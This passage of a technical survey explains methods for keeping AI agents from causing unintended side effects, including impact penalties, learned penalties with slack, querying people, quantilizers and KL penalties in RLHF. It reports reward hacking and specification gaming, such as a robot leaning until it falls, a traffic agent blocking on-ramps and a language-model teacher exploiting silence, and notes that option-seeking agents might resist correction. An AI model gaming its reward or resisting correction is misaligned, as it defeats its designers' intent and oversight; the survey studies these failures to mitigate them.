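A designer can also get a penalty from averages, without an adversary. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, consider an agent that does not yet know its true objective. It has a probability distribution over possible objectives, and at each step there is a chance p that a person tells it the right one. They prove that until then the agent does best, on average, by maximising

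R̄(s) − [p/(1 − p)] · E[V(s⁰) − V(s)],

with the discount γ reduced to (1 − p)γ. R̄ is the average of the possible rewards. V(s) is the most the agent could earn from state s under an objective drawn from the distribution, and s⁰ is the state it would have reached by following a baseline policy. The expression has the form of an impact penalty, with p/(1 − p) as the penalty weight. If the agent expects to wait 11 steps for the correction, the weight is 0.1, and if it expects to wait two steps, the weight is 1. If nobody will ever correct the objective, the weight is zero, because an agent that never learns of a better goal has no use for spare options.

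This result justifies only part of AUP. Its baseline term V(s⁰) doesn't depend on what the agent does, so every baseline leads to the same policy. In AUP the baseline matters a great deal because the penalty uses an absolute value, which the averaging argument does not produce. The objective in this result also gives the agent a bonus for increasing V. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that seeks options might prevent people from correcting it, but their model rules this out by assuming that the correction arrives whatever the agent does. They say they have not derived any existing method from their theory, and that the choice of baseline "remains more of an art than a science".

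They also tested AUP by this standard in two of the 2019 grid worlds. The agent acted for ten steps and then switched to one of 1,000 random objectives. AUP did better than an agent with no penalty on 78 percent of these objectives in the crate world, but on only 49 percent in the world with a person to avoid. They don't know why the results differ. In both worlds, AUP had a large advantage with the objective people would actually have wanted, and it lost very little with exactly the opposite objective.

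### When inaction is a poor comparison

Most of the experiments used worlds in which an idle agent does no harm. Lindner and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when the agent has to keep something under control. A self-driving car that does nothing on a highway, for example, will probably crash. Krakovna and colleagues noticed in 2018 that on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Under the stepwise baseline, a car that spills the passenger's coffee therefore receives no penalty, because the crash would have spilled it too. Comparing against inaction from an earlier point does not help if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving.

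Krakovna and colleagues (2020) reply that a baseline should describe what happens by default, which may well be bad, because the agent is not to blame for outcomes it didn't cause. This is a reasonable account of blame, but the agent did spill the coffee, and the penalty still doesn't count it. Following the road would be a better baseline for a car, but somebody has to design and test that policy for each application, as the X-29's engineers had to do for the aircraft's backup controller. Doing nothing is safe when people remain in charge. In Marklund and colleagues' example, if a coding agent for an electricity grid stays idle, human operators run the grid as before.

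In a chaotic environment where any movement eventually changes the weather, the world after an ordinary action differs enormously from the world after inaction. A large λ then stops the agent from moving, and a small one lets it cause harm, because the penalty doesn't distinguish a hurricane from a harmless change in the clouds. Better prediction makes this worse, since a more accurate agent foresees more of the differences. In robust control, by contrast, a better model lets the engineer shrink the uncertainty set and be less cautious.

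Describing the world more coarsely helps somewhat, but a coarse description still includes the weather. Lindner and colleagues prefer comparing probabilities instead of single histories, as Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein suggested in 2017. Rain next month may be equally likely whether or not the agent moves today, even though the exact weather would differ. When Lindner and colleagues wrote, they knew of no penalty that did this.

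Their example of a chemical plant shows that the size of an impact alone is a poor guide to its harm. The plant's controller earns reward for production and pays a penalty for each tonne of waste. Suppose one reaction releases a tonne of poison and another, equally productive, releases three tonnes of oxygen. For any positive λ, the controller chooses the poison, unless λ is so large that it shuts the plant down. Such a penalty also discourages good side effects, such as removing carbon dioxide from the air with no drawbacks. A designer using AUP could choose auxiliary goals that distinguish poison from oxygen, but would then have to write down what people value, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

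### Choosing the penalty weight

The usual advice is to start with a large λ, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the agent can go straight from inaction to harm. For example, the parcel robot penalized by the count of displaced objects behaves well for λ between 2 and 4. A designer who starts at 9 and lowers λ in steps of 4 sees the robot stand still at 9 and at 5, then break the vase at 1.

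Changing λ in smaller steps doesn't always help. Suppose the way around the vase takes eight steps and scores 2 − λ, while the direct route still scores 6 − 2λ. The robot takes the direct route when λ is below 3 and stands still when it is above 3. No value of λ makes it go around. With the two auxiliary goals of the AUP example, the robot still takes this longer detour when λ is between 0.4 and 2, so a better measure of impact can create a safe range of λ that didn't exist under a crude one.

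A similar difficulty arose in training agents on SafeLife. When the final λ was well above 0.5, the AUP agent stopped moving entirely. Turner and colleagues raised λ gradually from a very small value, so that the agent learned its task before side effects were heavily penalized. If the penalty is too strong too early, the agent has no time to adapt and learns to do nothing.

Lindner and colleagues mention that λ can also stand for a constraint. The designer sets a limit on impact, and some λ makes the penalized problem give the same answer as the constrained one. In the eight-step example no such λ exists, but the constraint itself works. If the robot may displace at most one object, it goes around. The limit has to hold on every delivery, because if it held only on average, the robot could do better by taking the direct route half the time and standing still the other half, which averages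 one displaced object and 3 points.

A stability margin is easier to choose than λ. A gain margin of 6 decibels means the same thing on any aircraft, but the meaning of λ depends on the units of the reward and of the impact measure, so a good value for one task is little guide to the next. Engineers can also measure a margin without destabilizing the aircraft, as the X-29 team did in flight. Nobody has an equivalent test for how close an agent is to an unacceptable side effect, because that depends on what people value. Both the margin and the penalty give up some performance on the nominal problem, and the right amount to give up depends on how wrong the designer expects to be.

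Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, avoid choosing λ in advance. They keep AUP's penalty but replace the auxiliary Q-values with scores from several overseers, which can be small language models. The agent pays for each overseer whose score for an action differs from its score for a safe baseline action. After every step the system updates the weight:

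λ_new = λ + η·(loss − α).

The loss is between 0 and 1, α is the rate of violations that the designer will accept, and η sets the speed of adjustment. Above some threshold value of λ the agent always takes the baseline action, provided that the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently. Overman and Bayati assume that the baseline action causes no loss, and they prove that the average loss after n steps is then at most

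α + [(threshold − starting λ)/η + 1]/n,

even if an opponent chooses the situations. With a threshold of 0.8, a starting λ of zero and η = 0.1, the extra term is 9 percentage points after 100 steps and 0.9 after 1,000.

They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games whose scenes are labeled for deception, theft and other ethical violations. One language model played and five weaker ones served as overseers. The baseline was whichever available action had the fewest violations. The next table gives averages over ten 100-step runs of one game.

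| Accepted violation rate (α) | Actual violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |

The first reduction in violations did not lower reward, and the step from 10 to 5 percent lowered it by about a fifth. A designer can use such a table to weigh violations against reward, much as an engineer weighs margin against speed, but cannot do this from the value of λ alone.

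However, the method finds the right λ by letting violations happen. With α at 5 percent and η at 0.1, each harmless step lowers λ by 0.005 and each full violation raises it by 0.095, so λ keeps falling until the agent commits about one violation in 20 steps. The X-15's adaptive controller found its gain in a similar way, by raising it until the aircraft began to oscillate. Allowing violations is acceptable if a single one does little damage and somebody notices it. Overman and Bayati say their method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend separate monitoring of individual actions for those.

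## The box and the rug: harm the agent's model cannot represent

An impact penalty counts only the changes that the agent's model predicts. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, study a robot that must push a box across a room as quickly as possible. Its model covers the robot, the box and the time each move takes, but nobody thought to include the effect of sliding the box over a rug. The fastest route crosses the rug, so the robot takes it and leaves the rug dirty.

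The parcel robot predicted the broken vase, but its objective gave the vase no weight. An agent can also have a suitable objective but lack knowledge it needs. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, a survey by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, mentions self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for gulls standing in the road. People wanted the cars to avoid obstacles, but the cars lacked the knowledge that they could edge forward to startle the birds. Developers later added it. In the rug example, the designers left out both the dirt and the fact that anyone minds it.

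### A learned penalty and a limited detour

The robot starts with no knowledge of side effects and learns about them in three steps. It first collects penalties for particular actions in particular states, either from a person or by trying actions out. It then fits a statistical model to predict the penalty in states where it has no data. Finally, it plans again, with the task as its first objective and the learned penalty as its second.

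Even then, the robot does not predict dirt. Its states, actions and transition probabilities stay the same, and the only addition is a penalty for pushing the box on certain surfaces. The penalty can replace the missing dynamics if the harm is immediate and depends only on the present state and action, so Saisubramanian and colleagues restrict the method to such cases and also exclude safety-critical harm.

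The designer sets a *slack* δ, the most task reward the robot may give up to reduce side effects. With no slack, the robot could consider only the fastest routes. To find a suitable value, the planner solves the task twice, the second time without any action known to cause a side effect. The difference between the two optimal values is the smallest slack that allows the robot to avoid all the known side effects. If the second problem has no solution, no slack is large enough to avoid them all.

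A slack is easier to choose than a penalty weight because it is in the units of the task. It can also work where no weight does, as with the parcel robot's eight-step detour around the vase. The detour scores 4 points less than the direct route and standing still scores 6 less, so with a slack of 4 or 5 the robot takes the detour.

The planner enforces the slack one state at a time. It keeps an action a only if

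max over a′ of Q₁(s, a′) − Q₁(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)δ,

where Q₁(s, a) is the most task reward the robot can expect after taking action a in state s. Discounted losses of at most (1 − γ)δ per step add up to at most δ, so the robot stays within the slack. But the rule is conservative, like the small-gain test. The experiments used γ = 0.95, which allows a loss of only δ/20 at any one step. Taken literally, the rule rejects a detour that gives up 4 points at the first turn unless δ is at least 80, although solving the task twice gives a slack of 4.

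### What the robot learned from feedback

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the method on 15-by-15 grids, with five layouts for pushing a box and five for driving. In the driving task, a car that drives fast through a puddle splashes water, which is worse if pedestrians are near. Driving slowly doubles the penalty for each move. The penalty for harm was 10 if it was severe and 5 if it was mild.

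| Feedback | What the robot receives | Result when the harm was avoidable |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | The exact penalty for randomly chosen actions | Much less harm after 500 queries |
| Strict approval | A yes or no for randomly chosen actions | Much less harm after 500 queries |
| Lenient approval | A no only when the harm is severe | Worse, because the robot never learns about mild harm |
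| Corrections | A better action whenever a person stops it | Fewest samples, but constant supervision |
| Demonstrations | Complete routes to compare with its own | Harm sometimes remained |
| Exploration | Penalties from its own trials in a simulator | Effective after a reasonable number of trials |

The calculated slack was typically within 15 percent of the task's expected cost. Reducing the slack to 40 percent of its calculated value tended to leave more harm and changed the task cost little. In layouts where some harm was unavoidable, the calculation gave no finite slack, so the experimenters used 15 percent. The robot still reduced the harm, but strict approval worked less well because a plain "no" doesn't distinguish a mild harm from a severe one.

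In a later version, the robot also chooses where to ask and what form of feedback to request. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) replaces the slack with fixed, equal weights on the task and the learned penalty. In a city navigation task with unavoidable harm, the average task cost rose 36 percent, from 36.1 to 49.2. A 15 percent slack would have capped it at about 41.5. A planner that knew the true penalties had a cost of 51.4, so bad learning does not explain the increase.

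Feedback can also supply the missing dynamics. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) compares feedback with a side-effect penalty in language-model agents whose favours for one team can harm another team that is absent. In situations designed as traps, 43.9 percent of favours did harm. The penalty cut this to 24.1 percent, but the agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5 percent instead of 77.5. Automatic reports that traced broken tests to the responsible code cut the harm rate to 20.7 percent, and the agents granted 87 percent of favours. Once the agents knew the consequences, they could often find a safer way to help.

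### When the rug and the floor look the same

In the main experiments, the robot's state included the type of surface under it. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed this information, the penalty could depend only on whether the robot was pushing the box, and the robot became worse at avoiding harm.

Suppose a fifth of the pushing moves in the data cross the rug, with a penalty of 10 each, and the rest have no penalty. The best prediction for a model that can't represent the rug is a penalty of 2 for every pushing move, on the rug or off it. This gives the robot a reason to push the box as few times as possible, which sends it straight across the rug. More feedback only makes the estimate of 2 more precise. A predictor that used the robot's coordinates could learn where the rug was, but it would be wrong as soon as somebody moved the rug.

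Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, found the same limit with a robot arm that should avoid a laptop only when carrying an open cup. An earlier learning method, whose inputs did not record whether a cup was open, learned the same rule for open and closed cups. Two new models given this information had almost no error for closed cups. The new methods also let a person teach the robot by moving objects while its motion stays fixed, which shows more clearly which object matters. But the designers still specified attributes such as open, fragile and hot by hand.

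A robot that runs on a large language model may know about rugs and still act unsafely. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of such models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 7 percent of single-turn tests even though a safe alternative was available. When it controlled a robot step by step, the figure was 38 percent. The single-turn result suggests that the model could usually recognize the hazards, so missing concepts probably don't explain most of the step-by-step failures.

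If the robot can't represent the harm, a person can change the room to prevent it. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this *environment shaping*. A change is robust if every policy within the robot's slack keeps the harm below a set tolerance. Covering the rug with a protective sheet is robust. Moving the rug off the robot's present route may not be, because another acceptable route might cross the new spot. In simulation, a designer who had seen at most five of the robot's runs could choose a change that prevented the harm without slowing the robot. This required no new information for the robot, though the designer had to know that boxes dirty rugs.

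### How a slack differs from a margin

Designers accept some loss of performance whether they use a slack or a stability margin. An engineer who sets a gain margin of 6 decibels fixes the protection in advance and then finds out how much performance is lost. A slack of 15 percent instead fixes the maximum loss in advance, and the protection depends on what feedback has revealed.

Before any feedback, the learned penalty is zero everywhere. The planner breaks ties in favour of the task, so the robot takes the fastest route and the slack protects nothing. After feedback about one rug, the robot can avoid other rugs with the same surface type, but it will still drag the box over a power cable that nobody has mentioned, even if it has enough slack left to go around.

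A gain margin or an uncertainty set also covers causes the engineer never considered, as long as their combined effect stays within the bound, but the slack has no such bound on harm that is still unknown.

Putting safety first does not help a planner avoid a harm that its model leaves out. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) compares ways to plan a short path around an unsafe region. A penalty, or a constraint that tolerates some risk, can produce a path that cuts through the region, while a planner that minimizes risk before length stays out. Saisubramanian and colleagues agree that safety-critical harm may require this order of priorities. But the planner can minimize only the risks it has been given, so it would not account for the unmentioned cable.

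### Asking before changing anything

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh have the robot ask a person before it makes a change that could do harm. They describe the world with features, such as the position of each box and the cleanliness of each carpet. Some features are marked *free*, meaning the robot may change them, and others are marked *locked*. The robot treats unmarked features as locked until a person says otherwise. It therefore protects a carpet that nobody has mentioned, which the slack method would not do.

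To limit the burden on the person, the robot asks only once, about at most k features. It first discards features that no optimal plan would change, whatever the answers. Ordinary worst-case planning can't choose among the rest, because in the worst case every answer is "no" and all questions are equally useless. Zhang and colleagues instead choose the question that minimizes the largest possible *regret*, the amount by which another question could have led to a better result.

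Suppose a route known to be safe takes 12 steps, a route over a carpet takes 6 and a route through a closed door takes 8. The robot may ask about only one feature. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is locked and the door is free. It then walks 12 steps, when asking about the door would have let it walk 8, so its regret is 4. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the door is locked and the carpet is free, and its regret is 6. The robot therefore asks about the carpet.

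In 1,500 random layouts with ten carpets, the algorithm found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, and was much faster as k grew. A greedy method that built the question one step at a time often did as well when k was small. Its largest shortfall in the reported results came when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets.

That method assumes the robot already knows one safe route. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) drops this assumption and lets the robot ask one question at a time until it finds a safe route or proves that none exists. If none exists, it stops and tells the person. The order of the questions affects how many the robot needs to ask. Suppose two routes both require changing the same door, and each requires one other change. The door is free to change with probability 0.5, and each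 of the other features with probability 0.6. Asking about the door first takes 1.7 questions on average, while starting with a feature more likely to be free takes 2.24.

The protection covers only features on the robot's list, so a robot with no feature for the rug can't lock it or ask about it. Zhang and colleagues assume in the first paper that the robot has a complete model of how its actions change the listed features, and in the second that the person understands them.

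Newer methods let robots ask better questions but still need a list of candidate features. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot starts from a person's demonstrations. If the distance to a laptop varies widely between demonstrations, the person may not care about it or may have been concentrating on something else. The robot names the feature and asks for demonstrations that take it into account. In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, this raised a normalized reward score by 0.021, while asking for more demonstrations without an explanation lowered it by 0.018. In simulation, a language model removed irrelevant features from the list, but the designers had supplied the candidates. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) also assumes a candidate list. Language models can help write such lists, which should make omissions rarer but does not bound the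 harm from features that are still missing.

| Method | What the agent must represent | What happens to harm nobody has mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| AUP and relative reachability | The effect and how it changes the agent's options | Penalized if the model predicts a loss of options (or, for AUP, a gain) |
| Learned penalty with slack | The conditions in which the harm occurs | Ignored until feedback reveals it |
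| Minimax-regret querying | Every feature that matters and how actions change it | Prevented if the feature is on the list |
| Environment shaping | Only what the task requires | Prevented only if a change to the room happens to stop it |

### Bounding everything else

An engineer can bound a plant's modelling error without knowing its causes because all the omitted effects show up in the same measured outputs. But no sensor measures the combined harm of a dirty rug and a frightened cat, and the two have no common unit until somebody decides how much each matters.

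Testing agents one at a time can also miss harm, as it missed the satellite's instability. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) considers warehouse robots that do no harm alone but block a corridor when several carry large shelves through it. A central monitor divides the blame among the robots and gives each its own penalty, but it needs a model of the harm to do this.

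A coarse bound on harm is easier to get by limiting the agent. A robot that can't leave a room can't drag a box over a rug next door, whatever its model omits. Marklund and colleagues discuss two limits that aren't physical, keeping a policy close to a base policy and stopping training early. They interpret both as limits on how much the agent learns about its environment. Neither requires a list of possible harms, but both also restrict the good the agent can do.

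A track record can also bound how often a robot causes harm. If a robot has made 300 deliveries without a complaint, then with 95 percent confidence at most about 1 percent of its deliveries cause harm that people would notice and report. This includes harm to rugs, cables and things nobody has thought of, provided that conditions stay the same. The bound doesn't limit how bad the harm is, and it applies only to the policy that made those deliveries. If the robot replans and finds a faster route, the 300 deliveries are no longer good evidence that it is safe.

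## Keeping a policy close to a trusted one: quantilizers and KL penalties

The 300 clean deliveries would still be useful evidence if the robot's new policy stayed close enough to the old one. Suppose the new policy never takes any action more than ten times as often as the old one did. If the old policy caused harm in at most 1 percent of deliveries and conditions stay the same, the new one will cause harm in at most 10 percent, even if nobody knows what the harm is.

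In several methods, the designer picks a *reference policy*, a way of behaving that people already trust, and limits how far the optimized policy may depart from it. The reference policy serves as the baseline, as inaction often does in an impact penalty, but unlike inaction it can do useful work.

### Choosing at random from the best actions

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer* in 2015. It ranks the reference policy's possible actions by the written objective, then samples from the best fraction q of them in proportion to how often the reference policy takes each. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to take them. With q = 1, the agent imitates the reference policy, and as q approaches zero, it becomes an ordinary optimizer over the actions that policy might take.

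Write D(a) for the probability that the reference policy takes action a, and Q(a) for the quantilizer's probability. The quantilizer drops every action outside the best fraction q and multiplies the probabilities of the rest by 1/q so that they sum to one. Q(a) is therefore never more than D(a)/q. Let c(a) be the expected cost of action a in every respect that the objective leaves out, and suppose that this cost is never negative. Then

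Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ [D(a)/q]·c(a) = (1/q)·Σ D(a)·c(a).

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the reference policy's, whatever the cost function.

Suppose a trusted courier takes a shortcut once in 10,000 deliveries, causing 1,000 points of harm, and otherwise does no harm. The courier's expected harm is 0.1 points per delivery, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has an expected harm of at most 10 points. It reaches that limit if the objective ranks the shortcut in the top 1 percent, because it then takes the shortcut once in 100 deliveries. An optimizer that ranks the shortcut first takes it every time, causing 1,000 points of harm per delivery.

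A quantilizer scores at least as high on the written objective as any other policy with the same guarantee. The guarantee has to hold even when only one action is harmful, so the policy can't take any action more than 1/q times as often as the reference policy does. A quantilizer scores highest within that limit because it takes the highest-ranked actions as often as the limit allows.

Like the small-gain theorem, this guarantee needs only a limit on the unknown part, which here is the reference policy's average cost. It covers missing dynamics as well as missing values, because c(a) is the cost of what the action really does, and the agent's model affects only how actions are ranked. If the parcel robot's model omits the loose floorboard, a quantilizer still breaks the vase at most 1/q times as often as the reference policy.

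But a small risk multiplied by a hundred may still be too large. To show from a clean record alone that a reference policy causes a disaster less than once in a million actions, people would have to watch about three million actions. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could still cause a disaster once every 10,000 actions.

### Tests of quantilizers and best-of-N sampling

The bound also fails if the objective omits large benefits as well as costs. Suppose half of a trader's usual actions gain 1,000 points in some unmeasured respect and the other half lose 1,000. The trader's average is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might keep only the actions that lose. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proved that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the unmeasured part has an upper limit. If it has no limit in either direction, only imitation has any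 guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the agent's reward differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward but earned reward for leaning forward, so an ordinary reinforcement learning agent leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers trained on human demonstrations did better than the ordinary agent in all three tasks. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, a hill-climbing car and a pinball game. The pinball game was the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee.

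*Best-of-N sampling*, a common method, gives much the same bound. A model produces N responses and a scoring program picks the one it scores highest. A particular response is at most N times as likely to appear among N draws as in a single draw, so N takes the place of 1/q. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that for a broad class of such methods, true quality first rises and then falls as selection becomes stronger.

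*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that robot controllers have this problem too. As N grew, selection increasingly favoured actions whose scores were too optimistic. Picking at random among the high scorers helped modestly. The controller completed tasks safely 43.8 percent of the time without selection, and about 8 or 9 percentage points more often with N = 75 and the better settings for randomness. Picking too randomly lost most of that gain.

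### The KL penalty in language model training

Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a *reward model* that predicts which response people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy for what people want, and it is most reliable for responses like those in its training data. *Reward hacking* means getting a high proxy reward without doing what the designers intended. *Over-optimization* occurs when further training raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

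To limit both, developers usually subtract a penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective as

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x. This is the KL-regularized objective from worst-case planning, except that a larger β now means a stronger penalty. The reference policy π_ref is often the language model as it was before this stage. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the objective to work on optimal control by Kappen and Todorov, which Ziegler and colleagues adopted for language models in 2019.

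The best policy for this objective multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses this formula to explain reward hacking. With β = 0.1, if two responses start out equally likely and one scores a point higher, it becomes about 22,000 times more likely than the other. The factor exp(r/β) grows without limit as the score rises, whereas a quantilizer never multiplies a probability by more than 1/q. The KL penalty therefore gives little protection against a single response with a hugely inflated score.

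A limit on KL divergence restricts rare actions only loosely because the divergence is an average of logarithms. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes the courier's shortcut at most 1 percent of the time. Its divergence is ln 100, or 4.6 *nats* (the unit for natural logarithms), and another policy with the same divergence could take the shortcut 57 percent of the time.

### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when a KL penalty is enough to keep an imperfect reward useful. It treats the proxy reward as the true value plus an error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

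They proved that if the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence, yet are no better than the reference policy. To construct one, they choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of rewards above t to c/t, where c is a constant. For example, suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t² for any t above 1, and let c = 5.

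| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding it, reference policy | Chance, new policy | Rise in average proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20 | 9.9 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 200 | 10 | 0.038 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 200,000 | 10 | 0.00007 |

The gain consists entirely of error, and the KL penalty for it shrinks towards zero, so no value of β removes the incentive to exploit it. If the errors were instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergences could raise the average error by at most 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01.

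Heavy-tailed errors in the reward can remove the benefit of quantilizing. Kwa and colleagues also considered an agent that, like a quantilizer, picks at random among outcomes with a reward above some threshold. If the errors are independent of the true value and have much heavier tails, the average true value returns to the reference policy's as the threshold rises, so the agent gains nothing from being more selective. The quantilizer's bound on harm still holds.

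The KL penalty works much better when the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. The true value can then grow without limit as β shrinks, if it has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models, using 30,000 random sequences and 16,000 texts from a chat model, and found mostly light tails. They also searched for text with an extreme reward. A policy that used the highest-reward text they found 1 percent of the time would be 13.35 nats from the chat model but gain less than 0.03 in average reward.

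Independence is the more doubtful assumption. In 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured over-optimization of reward models, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues suspect that responses with large errors also tend to have features that people dislike. They conclude that the KL penalty can't by itself explain why RLHF has worked. Capping the reward would remove heavy tails, but a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

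### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) includes a simulation in which a few self-driving cars try to shorten everyone's commute. A designer might reasonably choose average speed as a proxy because it correlates with short commutes when people drive normally. But an agent that maximizes average speed blocks the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moves fast while cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

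They call a proxy *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is r in the situations that the reference policy encounters. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from the reference policy's average. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus a remainder with variance 1 − r². A policy close to the reference can't raise the average remainder by more than √((1 − r²)·χ²), where χ² is the *chi-squared divergence*. This is the average, under the new policy, of how many times more often it encounters each situation than the reference policy does, minus one. Subtracting the largest possible contribution from the remainder gives

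true gain ≥ (1/r)·[proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)].

For a quantilizer, χ² is 1/q − 1. The next table applies the bound to a single decision with a proxy whose normally distributed scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the true reward.

| Fraction q | Proxy gain | Lower bound on true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 1.27 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 1.75 | −0.06 |
| 1% | 2.67 | −4.1 |

Choosing from the best quarter guarantees an improvement, but choosing from the best tenth does not, even though its proxy score is higher. The quantilizer's own bound doesn't show this difference, because it only limits harm.

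Limiting chi-squared (χ²) divergence restricts rare actions more tightly than limiting KL does. An action taken 100 times as often as under the trusted policy contributes 99 times its new probability to χ² but only 4.6 times that probability to KL. A policy with the same χ² as the 0.01-quantilizer could take the courier's shortcut at most 10 percent of the time, while one with the same KL could take it up to 57 percent of the time.

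Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend comparing the situations two policies reach, not just their actions in each situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy reward gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. The next table gives the median true reward over five runs for policies trained on the proxy.

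| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

For insulin, nearly all of the improvement came from including states, since KL on states and actions reached −48.9. For RLHF, the two ways of measuring distance coincide because each response is a single decision, and the advantage of chi-squared was smaller than the variation between KL runs. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distinction to matter more as language models are used for tasks with many turns. They chose the best penalty weight for each method using the true reward, which a real designer would not have. *Robust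 Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) extends this work by optimizing for the worst case over correlated proxies.

### Small steps and an untrustworthy reference

MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. An agent that makes 20 decisions in a row, each with q = 0.5, may be up to 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely as the reference policy to carry out a particular sequence of 20 actions. If each decision does harm separately, the expected total is still at most twice the reference policy's. But if the harm comes from a combination of actions, such as a series of harmless-looking commands that together delete a backup, the only bound is the factor of a million. To keep the factor at 100 over 1,000 decisions, the agent could make each action at most 1.0046 times as likely, so it would do little more than imitate the reference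 policy.

All these methods also assume that the reference policy is safe. If it does harm 1 percent of the time, the bound on how often a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does harm is 100 percent, which is no protection. A language model's reference policy is usually a network trained to imitate people, and it may do things those people never would.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a careful imitator can't be sure what people would do in an unfamiliar situation, so it gives some probability to actions they would never take. Reinforcement learning can then make those actions more likely. For an idealised imitator, they proved that switching to a simple, nearly reward-maximising policy after an unprecedented event adds only a limited amount of KL divergence from the imitator. The limit does not depend on how long the agent then acts, and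 it rises extremely slowly with more training data.

They tested the idea with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. It had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for an episode of 256 *tokens*, the word fragments a language model produces one at a time. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With 20 nats, the agent used much of its budget early on to establish a pattern in which neither side said anything, and continuing the silence then used almost no more of it. Another language model picked the original teacher over the 10-nat agent 85 percent of the time and over the 20-nat agent 89 percent of the time.

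Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in probability. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even one of 22,000 real conversations. The agent was therefore probably more than 10 nats away from real people, although it stayed within 10 nats of the model that imitates them. With the same total budget, longer episodes made silence about as frequent or more frequent, even though the average divergence per token was smaller. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to limit the total divergence.

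Their proposed remedy is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible model of the trusted person, and assigns the remaining probability to asking for help. With high probability, a policy that stays close to this imitator is at least as close to the person. Nobody yet knows how to compute the imitator efficiently, and it needs people to be available when it asks for help.

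### Whether developers still use the penalty

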